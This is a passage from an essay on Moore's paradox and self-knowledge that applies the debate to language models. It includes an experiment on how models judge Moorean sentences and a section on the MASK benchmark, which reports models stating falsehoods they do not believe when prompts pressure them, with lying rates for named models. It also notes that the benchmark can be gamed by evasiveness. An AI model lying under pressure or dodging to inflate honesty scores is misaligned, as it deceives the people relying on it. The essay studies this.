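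Kate's case seems to count against all three, since it may have been reasonable of her to believe her therapist. Barnett discusses a similar case, in which many psychologists tell a man that he doesn't believe his mother loves him. Barnett doesn't rely on this example, because rules about logic face the same difficulty. If many logicians told you, wrongly, that one of your beliefs doesn't entail another, it would be reasonable to listen to them, but few people conclude from this that rationality has nothing to do with logic.

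### The argument that self-knowledge explains the absurdity

Smithies later developed his argument in a book, and Gertler (2021), in *Book Symposium*, reduces it to three steps:

1. Moorean beliefs are always irrational.
2. The best explanation of this is that rational thinkers know all of their beliefs.
3. So rational thinkers know all of their beliefs.

The second step depends on how good the rival explanations are. According to Smithies's "simple theory of introspection," believing that it is raining gives you a reason to think that you believe it, just as being in pain gives you a reason to think that you are in pain. You have this reason if and only if you have the belief. A thinker who responded perfectly to her reasons would therefore never be wrong about what she believes.

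Fernández (2005), in *Self-knowledge, rationality and Moore's paradox*, tries to explain this by looking at the evidence for the first-order belief. The water on the window makes it reasonable for the woman to believe that it is raining. On his account, she bases her belief that she believes it on the same evidence. Because the water supports both beliefs, it can't also support the thought that it is raining but she doesn't believe it.

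Smithies replies that evidence sometimes supports a proposition without supporting the claim that the person believes it. If the woman has good reason to think that she is irrational and often fails to draw the obvious conclusion, the water is still good evidence of rain but poor evidence that she believes it is raining. He gives a similar answer to Shoemaker, who said in discussing George that a man's evidence of rain is also evidence that he believes it is raining.

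Shoemaker begins his own case for the rule with a man who says that it is raining. When someone asks whether he believes it, the man answers "no" or "I don't know". Both answers sound absurd. Shoemaker concludes that a rational person who believes something, and considers whether he believes it, must believe that he does. If such a person also accepted a Moorean sentence about the rain, he would believe both that he believes it is raining and that he doesn't believe it, which is an ordinary contradiction.

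The answer "I don't know" is the more interesting one because the man who gives it isn't mistaken about his beliefs. If he is irrational, we need the second rule as well as the third. But the example is again about what people say, and the absurdity may come from his saying it.

### Sylvie and the Oracle

Barnett rejects the first step of the argument. He accepts that a Moorean belief is bound to be false, but he doesn't think this makes it irrational. Suppose a woman who knows no biology believes a doctor who tells her that her cortex, the outer layer of her brain, has stopped working. Her belief is bound to be false, because people presumably need a working cortex to believe anything, but it was still reasonable for her to trust the doctor.

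This woman can't see that her belief is bound to be false, whereas anyone can see this about a Moorean belief. So Barnett describes another woman, Sylvie, who can see it. Sylvie knows that the Oracle's predictions have always come true. Today, the Oracle predicts that Sylvie will not now come to believe any new conjunctions, which are statements that join two others with "and". She has excellent evidence that the Oracle made this prediction and that it is true. If she puts the two together, she gets "the Oracle predicted that I won't now believe any new conjunctions, and the prediction is true". But this is itself a new conjunction, so it will be false if she believes it.

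It would be silly for Sylvie to press a button that made her believe the conjunction. But she is considering whether it is true, not whether to give herself a belief, and all her evidence suggests that it is true. Barnett thinks that philosophers go wrong by treating beliefs like assertions, which people choose to make. If someone offered you a prize for believing that a tree in the park has exactly 224,618 leaves, it would be rational to press a button that gave you the belief, but the belief itself would be irrational. He thinks Sylvie's case is the reverse, and that she should believe the conjunction and then change her mind about the prediction when she notices that she believes it.

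George was in much the same position as Sylvie when the wet cat came in and he was leaving without his umbrella. If Sylvie should follow her evidence, so should George, and he will then rationally believe a Moorean sentence.

Barnett admits that Sylvie's case is tricky. Raleigh suggests a good reply in *Comments on Smithies*, although he is writing about Moorean beliefs and doesn't mention the Oracle. A person's evidence bears both on what is true and on what would be true if she came to believe it. Sylvie can tell in advance that her belief would be false, and on Raleigh's view that is a decisive reason not to have it.

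Smithies replies differently, calling the evidence for a Moorean belief "finkish", meaning that it vanishes when one tries to use it. A woman who doesn't yet believe that it will rain may have good evidence that it will, and also good evidence that she doesn't believe it. Once she comes to believe that it will rain, she loses the second piece of evidence. This is right if our evidence about our beliefs consists of the beliefs themselves, as the simple theory holds. But George's evidence is that he left his umbrella at home, and he will still have that evidence after he changes his mind about the weather. Smithies's reply works only if there couldn't be anyone like George, which is the point in dispute.

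Raleigh's reply doesn't have this fault, but it does little to support the self-knowledge requirements. Suppose Sylvie should refuse to believe the conjunction while continuing to believe each half of it. George can then do the same. He believes that it will rain, and he believes that he doesn't believe it will rain, but he refuses to believe the conjunction. He is then wrong about his own mind without ever holding a Moorean belief. Barnett points out that getting from a ban on Moorean beliefs to the third rule requires assuming that a person who is confident enough of two things should also believe them together. Anyone who excuses Sylvie from believing the conjunction has given up that assumption.

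A defender could say instead that rationality requires Sylvie both to believe the conjunction and not to believe it. But then George may also face conflicting requirements. He would be required to avoid a mistake about his own beliefs but not permitted to avoid it, which is very different from the idea that rational people know their own minds.

### Sadie's exam

Barnett accepts that it is normally irrational to assert a Moorean sentence. If he thinks a person could rationally believe one, he has to explain why she shouldn't assert it.

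His explanation starts with a true-or-false exam in which Sadie can mark each statement as true or leave it unmarked. She gets a small bonus for marking a true statement and a heavy penalty for marking a false one. The bonus and penalty are in the same proportion as the benefit of saying something true and the harm of saying something false in ordinary life. The first statement is "It will rain, but I, Sadie, don't believe that it will rain".

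Sadie shouldn't mark the statement. She only wants to mark truths and avoid marking falsehoods, not to persuade anyone, so Williams's account of what speakers are trying to do can't be the whole explanation. Barnett uses two other candidates to show that the reason could be something other than the irrationality of believing the statement.

Ned has not marked anything on his exam and expects to leave the last statement unmarked too. It reads "I, Ned, do not endorse any statements on this exam". Ned believes this, but he shouldn't mark it, because marking it would count as endorsing it and so make it false.

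Rachael's exam includes a statement that she is extremely risk-averse, which she believes on strong evidence. She is even more confident that an extremely risk-averse person wouldn't mark it, given the penalty. Marking it wouldn't make Rachael any bolder, but it would be a sign that she was bolder than she thought, so she shouldn't mark it.

Barnett thinks Sadie is like Rachael. Suppose Sadie is self-blind, and her behaviour has convinced her that she doesn't believe it will rain. She knows that when the penalty is so heavy, people tend to mark only what they believe. If she marks the statement, this will be evidence that she believes both halves of it. But if she believes the first half, that it will rain, the second half, that she doesn't believe it will rain, is false.

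### Working out Sadie's score

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey popularised a name for choices like this. A choice is unratifiable if, on the supposition that you are going to make it, you would expect to do better with a different one. Barnett defines this with a quantity U(B|A), the value you should expect from doing B on the supposition that you will in fact do A:

U(B|A) = Σ Cr(K|A) × v(KB)

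Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the outcome depends on what you do. Cr(K|A) is your credence in K supposing you do A, and v(KB) is the value of doing B if K is true. The sum runs over all the hypotheses. An option A is unratifiable if U(O|A) is greater than U(A|A) for some option O.

Barnett gives no figures for Sadie's exam, so these are only illustrative. Suppose Sadie gains 1 point for marking a true statement, loses 9 for marking a false one, and scores 0 for leaving a statement unmarked. If her credence in a statement is c, her expected score for marking it is c − 9(1 − c) = 10c − 9, which is positive only if c is greater than 0.9.

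If her credence is 0.95, her expected score is 9.5 − 9 = +0.5, so it seems she should mark the statement. But supposing that she marks it, she probably believes that it will rain, so the statement is probably false. If her credence on that supposition is only 0.3, her expected score is 3 − 9 = −6. She would have done better to leave it unmarked, so marking it is unratifiable.

But leaving the statement unmarked is also unratifiable. If Sadie is almost certain that she will leave it unmarked, supposing that she does barely changes her credence.

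| | Expected score for marking | Expected score for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing she marks it | −6 | 0 |
| Supposing she leaves it | about +0.5 | 0 |

Whichever option Sadie supposes she will take, the other looks better. Barnett therefore treats ratifiability as a matter of degree. An option's degree of ratifiability is its expected value minus that of the alternative, both calculated on the supposition that she takes the option. This gives −6 for marking the statement and about −0.5 for leaving it unmarked, so she should leave it unmarked.

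She can therefore be 95 per cent confident of a Moorean sentence and still rationally refuse to endorse it. George could likewise believe "it's raining, but I don't believe that it is" and keep it to himself, and he wouldn't need special access to his beliefs to see why he should. If this is right, the fact that asserting the sentence is irrational gives us no reason to think that believing it is irrational too.

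This explanation depends on a disputed view about rational choice. In an example that Barnett takes from Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that will kill every psychopath in the world. Paul would like to be rid of them and is confident he isn't one, but he is certain that only a psychopath would press the button. Barnett and Egan think he shouldn't press it. Others may say he should, since pressing it can't turn him into a psychopath. To be consistent, they would also have to say that Sadie should mark her statement, unless they can show that she shouldn't have believed it.

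*Moore's Paradox and the Priority of Belief Thesis* (Williams 2013) gives a separate reason to doubt that an explanation of the belief also explains the assertion. A patient who can't shake off a delusion might tell his therapist, "People are not following me but I believe that they are". His beliefs contradict each other, so holding both is irrational. But telling his therapist about them is sensible, because he wants her to know so that he can get help.

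### Where George would give himself away

Shoemaker argued that George's behaviour would never reveal his self-blindness. Barnett thinks this argument treats Moorean assertions as a guide to everything else George might do, and that they are a poor guide. Asserting a Moorean sentence gives evidence of both a first-order and a second-order belief in a single act, and being wrong has serious consequences. Barnett describes three situations that lack at least one of these features. In each, George has strong evidence of rain and believes that it will rain, but his behaviour suggests that he doesn't believe it.

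In the first, George takes an exam in permanent marker. The opening statement is that he does not believe right now that it will rain, and a later one is "It will rain". He can see that his answers ought to fit together. But he thinks the opening statement is true, and marking it gives him no reason to change his mind, so he marks it. Later he marks "It will rain" as well.

In the second case, a vendor has run out of ordinary umbrellas and offers George one that opens only if the renter did not believe, when renting it, that it would rain. The price is low enough that people will rent an umbrella unless they think it will be useless, so renting one is not strong evidence that a person expects rain. George rents it and gets wet. Someone who knew that they expected rain would not have rented it.

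In the third, George reads Sadie's statement with his own name in it, but the penalty for marking a falsehood is no larger than the bonus for marking a truth. People will now mark anything they think is more likely true than false, so marking a statement is weak evidence of belief. Say the bonus and penalty are one point each, and George's credence in the statement falls from 0.95 to 0.7 on the supposition that he marks it. He still expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, so he marks it.

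Barnett agrees with Shoemaker that it would be suspicious if people had a faculty for knowing their own minds that made no difference to what they did. But he draws the opposite conclusion, that we do have such a faculty and it does affect what we do, because it stops us from renting useless umbrellas.

Shoemaker's best reply is to appeal to transparency again. George would decide that it will rain, conclude that he believes it, and leave the umbrella alone. Barnett could answer that rain isn't evidence about anybody's mind, so a man who goes strictly by his evidence isn't entitled to reason this way. The disagreement is therefore about whether being rational is enough to entitle George to this step. If he takes it, he behaves as we do but was never self-blind, and if he doesn't, the vendor can detect his self-blindness.

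### Perfect thinkers and ordinary ones

If self-knowledge followed from rules of rationality that nearly everyone accepts, such as being consistent and acting sensibly on one's beliefs, then it would be impossible to describe, without contradiction, a thinker who kept those rules but was wrong about his own beliefs. Barnett describes such a thinker, whose mistake has no worse consequence than getting wet. He concludes that a requirement to know one's own beliefs would have to be a further rule with its own support, which Moore's paradox doesn't provide. He doesn't claim to have proved that there is no such requirement.

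Smithies also has an argument that doesn't rely on Moorean sentences. He holds that people are always in a position to know, by reflection alone, what it is rational for them to believe. Since that depends partly on what they already believe, they must be able to tell what they already believe. But many philosophers reject the claim about reflection. Barnett, for example, thinks a person can do what rationality requires without knowing that rationality requires it. Similarly, children can speak grammatically without knowing the rules of grammar.

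Smithies also has an answer to cases like Kate's. In one of Shoemaker's examples, a normally reliable psychiatrist mixes up her files and tells you that you have a repressed belief that you were adopted. You know that you weren't. It would seem unreasonable to ignore her, but if you take her word, you end up thinking "I believe that I was adopted, but I wasn't". Smithies separates two standards of rationality. You may be right to trust the psychiatrist by the standard that allows for human limitations, but not by the ideal standard, because an ideal thinker would respond perfectly to the facts about her own beliefs. He compares this with logic, where an ideal thinker would make no mistakes even if all the experts misled her.

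Gertler doubts that the ideal is very relevant to people. She thinks we sometimes, and perhaps always, have to infer our beliefs from evidence, which can mislead even a rational person. If ideal thinkers never face this problem, their example doesn't help people who do. She also notes that Smithies defines believing something as being disposed to judge it true when considering the question. A man may be disposed to judge that women lead as well as men, but still act and feel as if they don't. If belief also involves how people act and reason, the theory doesn't explain how this man could know what he believes.

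Raleigh has a related worry about knowing one's own experiences. He imagines someone whose visual field is filled with coloured dots that move and change too fast for her to follow any one of them. She can't say what each dot is doing, but this seems to be a limit on her attention, like short-sightedness, rather than a fault in her reasoning. Failing to know one's own beliefs may be a similar limit. In that case, Smithies's ideal thinker has better inner perception than George, as a defender of inner sense would say.

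### An AI that never says it

Suppose an AI system never produces a Moorean sentence. It may know what it believes. It may be wrong about what it believes but see, as Sadie does, that asserting such a sentence would be evidence against it. Or it may have learned that people don't talk like this. Developers who penalise a chatbot heavily for absurd answers have set it an exam much like Sadie's, so its avoidance of Moorean sentences is only weak evidence of self-knowledge.

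It might not even be good evidence that the system understands what is wrong with these sentences. Williams discusses the sentence "God knows that I am not a theist". Anyone who believes it must believe that God exists, and is therefore a theist, so the belief makes itself false in the usual Moorean way. But the sentence doesn't contain the words "I don't believe", so a system that had only learned to avoid that wording might accept it.

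Barnett's three situations suggest better tests. An experimenter could give the system strong evidence that it will rain tomorrow, along with a forged record of earlier answers in which it forecast a dry day. She would have to check from its advice and other choices that it still expected rain. Then she could ask about the rain and about its beliefs at separate times, make the penalty for mistakes small, or offer a bet that pays only if it rains and the system does not believe that it will.

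A system that took the bet would probably have based its view of its own beliefs on the forged record, as George based his on the umbrella he left at home. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the system might have some access to its own states, or might just have asked itself whether it was going to rain. Taking the bet wouldn't show that the system reasons badly. If Barnett is right, it followed the evidence it had, and its developers would need to give it a better source of information about its beliefs, because better reasoning wouldn't help.

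## Twelve language models and the sentence "it is raining, but I don't believe it"

A language model can avoid Moorean sentences without understanding what is wrong with them. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, therefore showed twelve models such sentences and asked whether the sentences made sense.

Eleven of the models came from Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4, three families whose weights anyone can download, and had between 3.7 and 36 billion weights. The twelfth was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. None is among the most capable models of 2026, and Zheng and colleagues accept that larger ones may behave differently. Each model answered both with "reasoning" on, so that it wrote out a train of thought first, and with it off.

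The test used 200 simple statements such as "The side gate is closed". Zheng and colleagues turned each one into a Moorean sentence ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), a coherent sentence ending "but that's okay", and a contradiction ending "but it isn't". They told the model to imagine that someone called Robin had said one of these sentences, and asked "Does what Robin says make sense?"

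A gate can be closed without Robin believing it, so a model that judged sentences only by whether they could be true would have accepted the Moorean ones. Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often, and the contradictions least often. People had put them in the same order in an earlier experiment, and only Haiku with reasoning departed from this order. Reasoning made every family accept the Moorean sentences less often, but by very different amounts. With reasoning, the Qwen models and Haiku rejected them, while K2 and Gemma still accepted about half.

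### Changing the words, then changing the situation

The models might give these answers only because they have learned that a certain string of words is bad. To check this, Zheng and colleagues first reworded the second half of the sentence in three ways that kept its meaning, for example as "but I don't think it is", and wrote two versions with harmless material in the middle, such as a remark that the back gate is closed too. No family accepted the changed sentences more often than the originals, though a few individual models did. K2 32B with reasoning, for instance, accepted every rewording more often.

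The changes were modest, because all five versions still contained "I don't believe" or "I don't think". A model that had learned to flag those words after a plain statement of fact would have passed. "God knows that I am not a theist" would have been a harder test, because it contains neither phrase.

The second check kept the sentence but changed the situation. Robin is now in a classroom where each pupil has to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Her worksheet says that the side gate is closed. She says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", which makes sense because she is only reading the first half aloud.

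The models' responses largely reflected whether Robin was reading aloud or making her own comment. The table gives the average change in acceptance, in percentage points, when she was reading aloud.

| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, with the first half on the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean, but not on the worksheet ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that") | −4 | +10 |

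The last two rows show whether a classroom setting makes any odd remark seem more acceptable. With reasoning, the setting had almost no such effect. Without reasoning it had some, but the Moorean sentence on the worksheet still gained far more acceptability than the other remarks. Most of the models therefore responded to what Robin was doing with the words, which a list of bad strings could not explain.

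### What Robin would say, and what a listener should conclude

Zheng and colleagues then asked how the models reach these verdicts. They used a theory of conversation known as the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener works backwards from the words. She considers in which situations the speaker would have chosen them, and concludes that the speaker is probably in one of those:

chance of a situation, given the sentence ∝ chance of the situation beforehand × chance that the speaker would say the sentence in it

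The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If Robin would never say the sentence in some situation, the last factor is zero. A listener who hears the sentence should then rule that situation out, however common it is.

The researchers questioned each model about both sides of such a conversation, using 50 of the 200 statements. They described a situation and asked how likely Robin was to say each of four things: that the gate is closed, that it isn't, that she doesn't know, or the Moorean sentence. Separately, they gave the model one of these sentences and asked how likely Robin was to have been in each of twelve situations. They built the list of situations from thousands of the models' own suggestions about why Robin might say such things.

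In one of the twelve, the side gate is closed, and Robin has just checked it and seen that it looked closed. But it has always been open at this time of day, she can't shake the feeling that it is open now, and she believes that it is. What she may say depends on the rule for assertion. If people should assert whatever their evidence justifies, she may say that the gate is closed and truthfully add that she doesn't believe it. Similarly, someone on a glass walkway who has seen the inspection results but still expects the glass to give way might say that it is safe but that she doesn't believe it. If people should assert only what they believe, Robin has to say that the gate isn't closed, and she may not assert the Moorean sentence.

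Most of the models followed the second rule when they predicted what Robin would say. With reasoning on, every Qwen, Gemma and Haiku model except the smallest Qwen ruled out the Moorean sentence in this situation, but three of the four K2 models allowed it.

The models that had predicted Robin would not use the Moorean sentence in this situation should have concluded, when given the sentence as listeners, that she was not in it. Most of them still treated the situation as possible, which Zheng and colleagues call a false positive. They measured false positives as a share of all the situations in which a model had predicted that Robin would not use the sentence. Without reasoning, the share was between .02 and .34, depending on the model family. With reasoning, it rose in every family, to between .27 and .58. The opposite mistake was less common, and its rate changed little. Only K2 36B-A4B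 was consistent in every situation both with and without reasoning, and two smaller models were consistent without it.

The size of this mismatch depends on where one draws the line between "unlikely" and "never". Even a rating above zero may mean that Robin would never use the sentence. Zheng and colleagues therefore measured the share of its ratings that each model gave to plainly wrong sentences in two easy situations, and treated any smaller share as zero. With reasoning, Haiku gave the Moorean sentence 7 per cent of its ratings in the gate situation, which counted as zero. The next table instead uses Haiku's published ratings without this adjustment, and shows what the formula would predict if all twelve situations were equally likely beforehand.

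| Robin's situation | How likely she is to say the Moorean sentence | Share a listener should give this situation | Share Haiku gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the gate is open despite her evidence | 7% | 9% | 15% |
| Reads aloud from her notes | 16% | 21% | 12% |
| Teases a worried friend | 18% | 23% | 12% |
| Has no evidence and no view | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Haiku's answers as a listener still differ from its answers as a speaker, but 9 per cent against 15 is a smaller gap than zero against 15. If a listener assumed that doubters like Robin were about three times as common as people reading aloud or teasing, they would rank the first three situations much as Haiku did. So these figures alone don't show that the model ignores what a speaker would say.

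The models' written reasoning is more informative. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,741 trains of thought and had another language model sort their steps. When the prompt gave no background about Robin, 70 per cent cited a rule, either that this is Moore's paradox or that a sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. When the background made the sentence reasonable, the models usually accepted it by finding another reading, for example that Robin was reporting what her notes said. None of the trains of thought included a step from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. In the earlier tests with changed words and situations, the Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their trains of thought.

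Haiku applied the rule most rigidly. It cited the rule every time in the gate situation, and about half the time it rejected Robin's sentence for that reason alone, even though the prompt had explained why she might say it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences" rather than as a requirement of speaking. They add that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its answer.

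### Why George would pass the same test

George, Shoemaker's self-blind man, also sees that Moorean sentences are wrong, but he works this out from his understanding of belief. Haiku could reach the same verdict by learning what philosophers have written about this sentence since 1942. So even if Shoemaker is right about George, a model's good judgement about Moorean sentences doesn't show that the model reasoned as George does.

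The contrast may be less sharp than Zheng and colleagues suggest. "Sincere assertion implies belief" is roughly Moore's own explanation of the absurdity, not just a fact about a sentence. A model that applies it to Robin's remark about the gate, but not to the line on her worksheet, partly understands what the rule is for. A philosophy student might also say "that's Moore's paradox" without explaining further, even though she could have worked out the answer if she had never heard of Moore.

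A more serious limit is that every question in the study was about Robin rather than the model answering it. George knows as well as anyone what it would be odd for another person to say. He would answer every question correctly, so a self-blind model could too.

### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

A Moorean sentence in the model's own voice would be more revealing if the model were asserting it. Robin's words were no longer absurd once she was reading them from a worksheet. If everything a chatbot produces is more like reading aloud than asserting, nothing it says about itself can be absurd in Moore's way.

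In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give three reasons to think that chatbots make assertions. Developers fine-tune them to give true answers, and people keep using them because the answers are often true. Chatbots also seem to do different things with the same words, since a false sentence is an error in an answer to a factual question but not in a story. When a user challenges an answer, chatbots often defend, explain or retract it.

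On the other side, many philosophers think that something can make assertions only if it can have beliefs. In 1973 the English philosopher Bernard Williams wrote that our concept of assertion depends on the idea of deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. Another obstacle to chatbots making assertions is that they may have no intentions, a view for which Williams and Bayne cite Reto Gubelmann, among others.

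According to the objection about intention, a chatbot that gives a wrong answer can only have malfunctioned. To give one on purpose, it would need a goal of its own, and its only goals are those that people built into it. A police officer who writes down the wrong number plate, by contrast, may have misread it or may be trying to get a particular driver into trouble.

*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from different premises: language models can't understand causes, understanding minds means understanding causes, and speech acts require understanding minds. This argument needs a stronger premise than the objection from intention does, since many of a model's answers at least appear to rely on knowledge of causes.

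In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn argue that a speaker can make assertions only if other people can penalise it for getting things wrong. They imagine a thermometer with a button for complaints, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. Losing people's trust isn't bad for the thermometer, so Butlin and Viebahn don't think it asserts anything about the temperature. They see little reason to think that losing trust is bad for current chatbots either.

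One could say instead that a chatbot speaks for the company behind it. Its Moorean sentences would then not be absurd, because the first half would be the company's assertion and the second half would be about the chatbot. A press officer could similarly announce that a product is safe and then admit to having private doubts. But Williams and Bayne point out that usually nobody at the company has seen the chatbot's answer, let alone endorsed it.

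Williams and Bayne start their own proposal with a toddler who is asked what she did today and says "zoo!" She seems to be doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, though she may only half understand her words and may know little about what her listeners think. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, and think chatbots do it too, with a different mixture of abilities. This seems right, and it implies that a chatbot's Moorean sentence can be somewhat absurd, depending on how far the chatbot is vouching for a fact in the first half.

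Even if chatbots assert nothing, we can still ask what they believe. A Moorean sentence seems confused even as a silent thought, and a model that can have beliefs could believe such a sentence without being able to assert it.

### "As an AI, I don't have beliefs"

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra". She asks whether it believes this, and it replies that, as an AI, it has no beliefs. Chatbots have often given replies like this. Together, the two answers amount to "Canberra is the capital of Australia, but I don't believe it".

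If the model has no beliefs, both answers are true and the first answer is at most a proto-assertion, so there is little to object to. But suppose a single underlying state governs the model's answers about Australian embassies, its flight recommendations to someone visiting the parliament, and its bets in a quiz. By the working definition, the model then believes that Canberra is the capital, and its second answer is false.

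A model's denial that it has beliefs doesn't show that it is mistaken about itself, because the denial may not express a second-order belief. A model that believed it had no beliefs should reason as if it had none. If it later says that it was wrong about something, and double-checks a date because it thinks it may have misremembered, its denial looks more like a line that its developers or training text supplied than a belief about itself.

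Denying that you have any beliefs is also less absurd than denying that you have a particular one. The philosopher Paul Churchland has argued that beliefs don't exist, because the idea of belief belongs to a mistaken theory of how minds work. Someone who agrees with him can say that it is raining but that she doesn't believe it, since nobody believes anything. We would think that she had an unusual view about belief, not that she didn't know her own opinion about the weather. A chatbot that denies having beliefs may be repeating a similar view about machines. A model that granted that it had beliefs, but denied having one that was plainly guiding its answers, would be better evidence of self-blindness.

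### Saying one thing under pressure and another when asked neutrally

A model can also contradict its own beliefs without mentioning them. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured how often models do so when they have an incentive to say something false. They wrote 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4 per cent). In one conversation, the prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact, for example in a grant proposal or a press statement. In other conversations, the researchers ask about the same fact without pressure.

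They ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two related questions. If all the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief. If the statement under pressure contradicts that belief, they count it as a lie. In about a quarter of the examples, the prompt supplies the true fact, so they skip the neutral questions and assume the model believes what it was told.

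In the first results, ten leading models of early 2025 lied at rates from 26.6 per cent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63 per cent (Grok 2). Models trained with more computing power scored higher on factual knowledge but not on honesty.

Newer models vary widely in how often they lie. On Scale Labs' public ranking, *MASK*, the share of examples on which a model does not lie ranges from about 42 to 96 per cent. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's own figures, gives 95.4 per cent for its Mythos Preview model, 90.3 for Opus 4.6 and 89.1 for Sonnet 4.6. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* tested seven recent models and found that most still fitted the old pattern, but two were far more honest than it predicts.

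These scores slightly overstate the models' honesty. A model counts as not lying if it evades the question under pressure, or if its neutral answers are so inconsistent that it has no clear belief to contradict. Scale Labs put such cases at roughly 25 to 35 per cent across models. A model with a score of 96 may therefore have plainly stated its belief in only 61 to 71 per cent of the examples. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum post, also criticises the scoring because a model could raise its score by becoming more evasive or less consistent.

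The experiment supplies something that the objection about the police officer said was missing. If a model gives the right figure every time it is asked neutrally but a wrong one in a press statement, malfunction is a poor explanation of the wrong one. A critic can still reply that the goal came from the prompt. Many of the prompts also give the model a part to play, and an actor who says he is the Prince of Denmark isn't lying. Ren and colleagues left out obviously fictional settings and chose situations in which the output could mislead someone, but they did not check separately whether the model intended to deceive. If the model is only playing a part, its false statement is closer to Robin's worksheet than to a lie.

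In a further test, Ren and colleagues followed each statement GPT-4o had made under pressure with a question designed to take the model out of its role and get it to say whether it had lied. Its answers matched their classification in 83.6 per cent of the clear cases. This may look like self-knowledge, since the model seems to recognise that it didn't believe what it said.

George could do just as well. To lie about the rain, he has to believe that it is raining and say that it isn't. He doesn't need beliefs about his own beliefs. If someone asks him afterwards whether he was telling the truth, he can look out of the window again, see the rain and say no.

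## A language model that answers "do you believe it?" by answering "is it true?"

George can admit to a lie about the rain by looking out of the window again. The British philosopher Gareth Evans thought that people ordinarily find out what they believe in much the same way. In a book published in 1982, he gave the example of being asked whether you think there will be a third world war. You answer by considering the state of the world, exactly as you would if asked whether there will be a third world war, rather than by searching your mind for an opinion.

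Evans wrote that you "must" answer "do you believe it?" by answering "is it true?", and Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020), in *Eyes directed outward*, think he went too far. A woman asked whether she believes there will be a third world war might truthfully reply that she has never thought about it and has no view, without considering world politics. They suggest keeping the weaker claim that people can settle a question about their own minds by settling a question about the world.

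### From "p" to "I believe that p"

Evans didn't explain how a conclusion about the war turns into a belief about oneself. The philosopher Robert Gordon calls the procedure an ascent routine. *Ascent routines for propositional attitudes* (Gordon 2007) describes a speaker who reuses the process that would produce a statement about the world to produce a statement about herself. For example, she reports her beliefs about the weather by reporting on the weather. According to *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection*, Gordon thinks that a speaker can reliably put "I believe that" in front of a statement without having a full concept of belief.

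Byrne (2011), in *Transparency, Belief, Intention*, asks more of the speaker. On his account she makes an inference, with "there will be a third world war" as its only premise and "I believe that there will be a third world war" as its conclusion. In other work he states this as a rule:

If p, believe that you believe that p.

To follow the rule is to believe the conclusion because one has recognised that p. Anyone who reasons in this way gets a true result, for a simple reason:

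1. She infers "I believe that p" from "p".
2. Nobody can infer something from a premise without believing the premise.
3. So she believes that p, which is what her conclusion states.

These steps don't require p to be true. Byrne borrows an example from the philosopher André Gallois, in which a man believes he will meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller told him so. His belief is false, and he has no good evidence for it. But if he reasons "I will meet a beautiful stranger, so I believe that I will", he is right about what he believes.

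Similar rules are much less reliable. "If p, believe that you know that p" fails whenever the person is wrong about p. "If p, believe that Fred believes that p" fails whenever Fred disagrees or has never heard of the matter. Fricke (2018), in *Reasoning and Self-Knowledge*, sees some merit in the rule about Fred, since other people share most of our beliefs, but it will often give false results.

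Byrne's rule therefore explains both special features of self-knowledge. It is more reliable than our methods for finding out what others believe, and each person can use it only on herself. It also needs no inner scanner, because it relies on abilities people already use to learn about the world.

### A conclusion that its premise doesn't support

The puzzle is that p gives no reason to accept "I believe that p". A ringing doorbell is evidence that somebody is at the door. But if the star Proxima Centauri has more than two planets, that is no evidence that you believe it does. You have never considered countless truths, so the truth of a statement neither proves that you believe it nor makes it likely that you do.

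Boyle calls it "mad" to infer "I believe that p" from "p". He imagines a person who has drawn this conclusion and then asks herself what shows that she believes p. The only answer she can get from the rule is "p", and she can see that this is irrelevant. Boyle thinks that to hold a belief is to go on finding it persuasive, so she should give up the belief that she believes p.

*Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* lists further ways the step differs from ordinary inference. If a woman supposes, for the sake of argument, that it is raining, she can infer that the streets are wet, but it would be absurd for her to infer that she believes it is raining. If her evidence of rain is poor, she should be less sure that the streets are wet, but she can be just as sure of what she believes.

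Byrne replies that a belief formed by the rule is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. He admits that a safe belief may still fall short of knowledge. But he thinks people already use this method, and he holds that we should take it to give knowledge unless someone produces a compelling reason to doubt it. Fricke adds that people can see why the method works, because a rational person comes to believe something by finding it to be true. This seems right, but it changes the evidence for the conclusion to a fact about the person, namely that she found p to be true.

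Conlan and colleagues point out that Proxima Centauri either has more than two planets or doesn't, so the rule as worded requires everyone to believe either that they think it does or that they think it doesn't. Most people believe neither and see nothing wrong with that, so they are not following the rule. The obvious fix is to apply the rule only when your enquiries have led you to conclude that p. But to know that they have, you would already need to know something about your own beliefs, and the rule was supposed to explain how you know that.

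They also consider whether the step might be a reflex, in which a judgement about the world simply causes a belief about oneself. They object that this would reintroduce the kind of special mechanism Byrne wanted to avoid.

Other philosophers deny that there is any step. Boyle thinks the woman already knew tacitly what she believed and has only made this explicit. *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* proposes that a person can judge that p and attribute that belief to herself in a single mental act. Boyle's view would suit a constitutive account, whereas Byrne's allows that a rational person might never take the step.

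### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks a language model, "Do you believe that Emi Koussi is the highest point in the Sahara?" Emi Koussi is a volcano, and its summit is indeed the highest point. The model could answer as follows:

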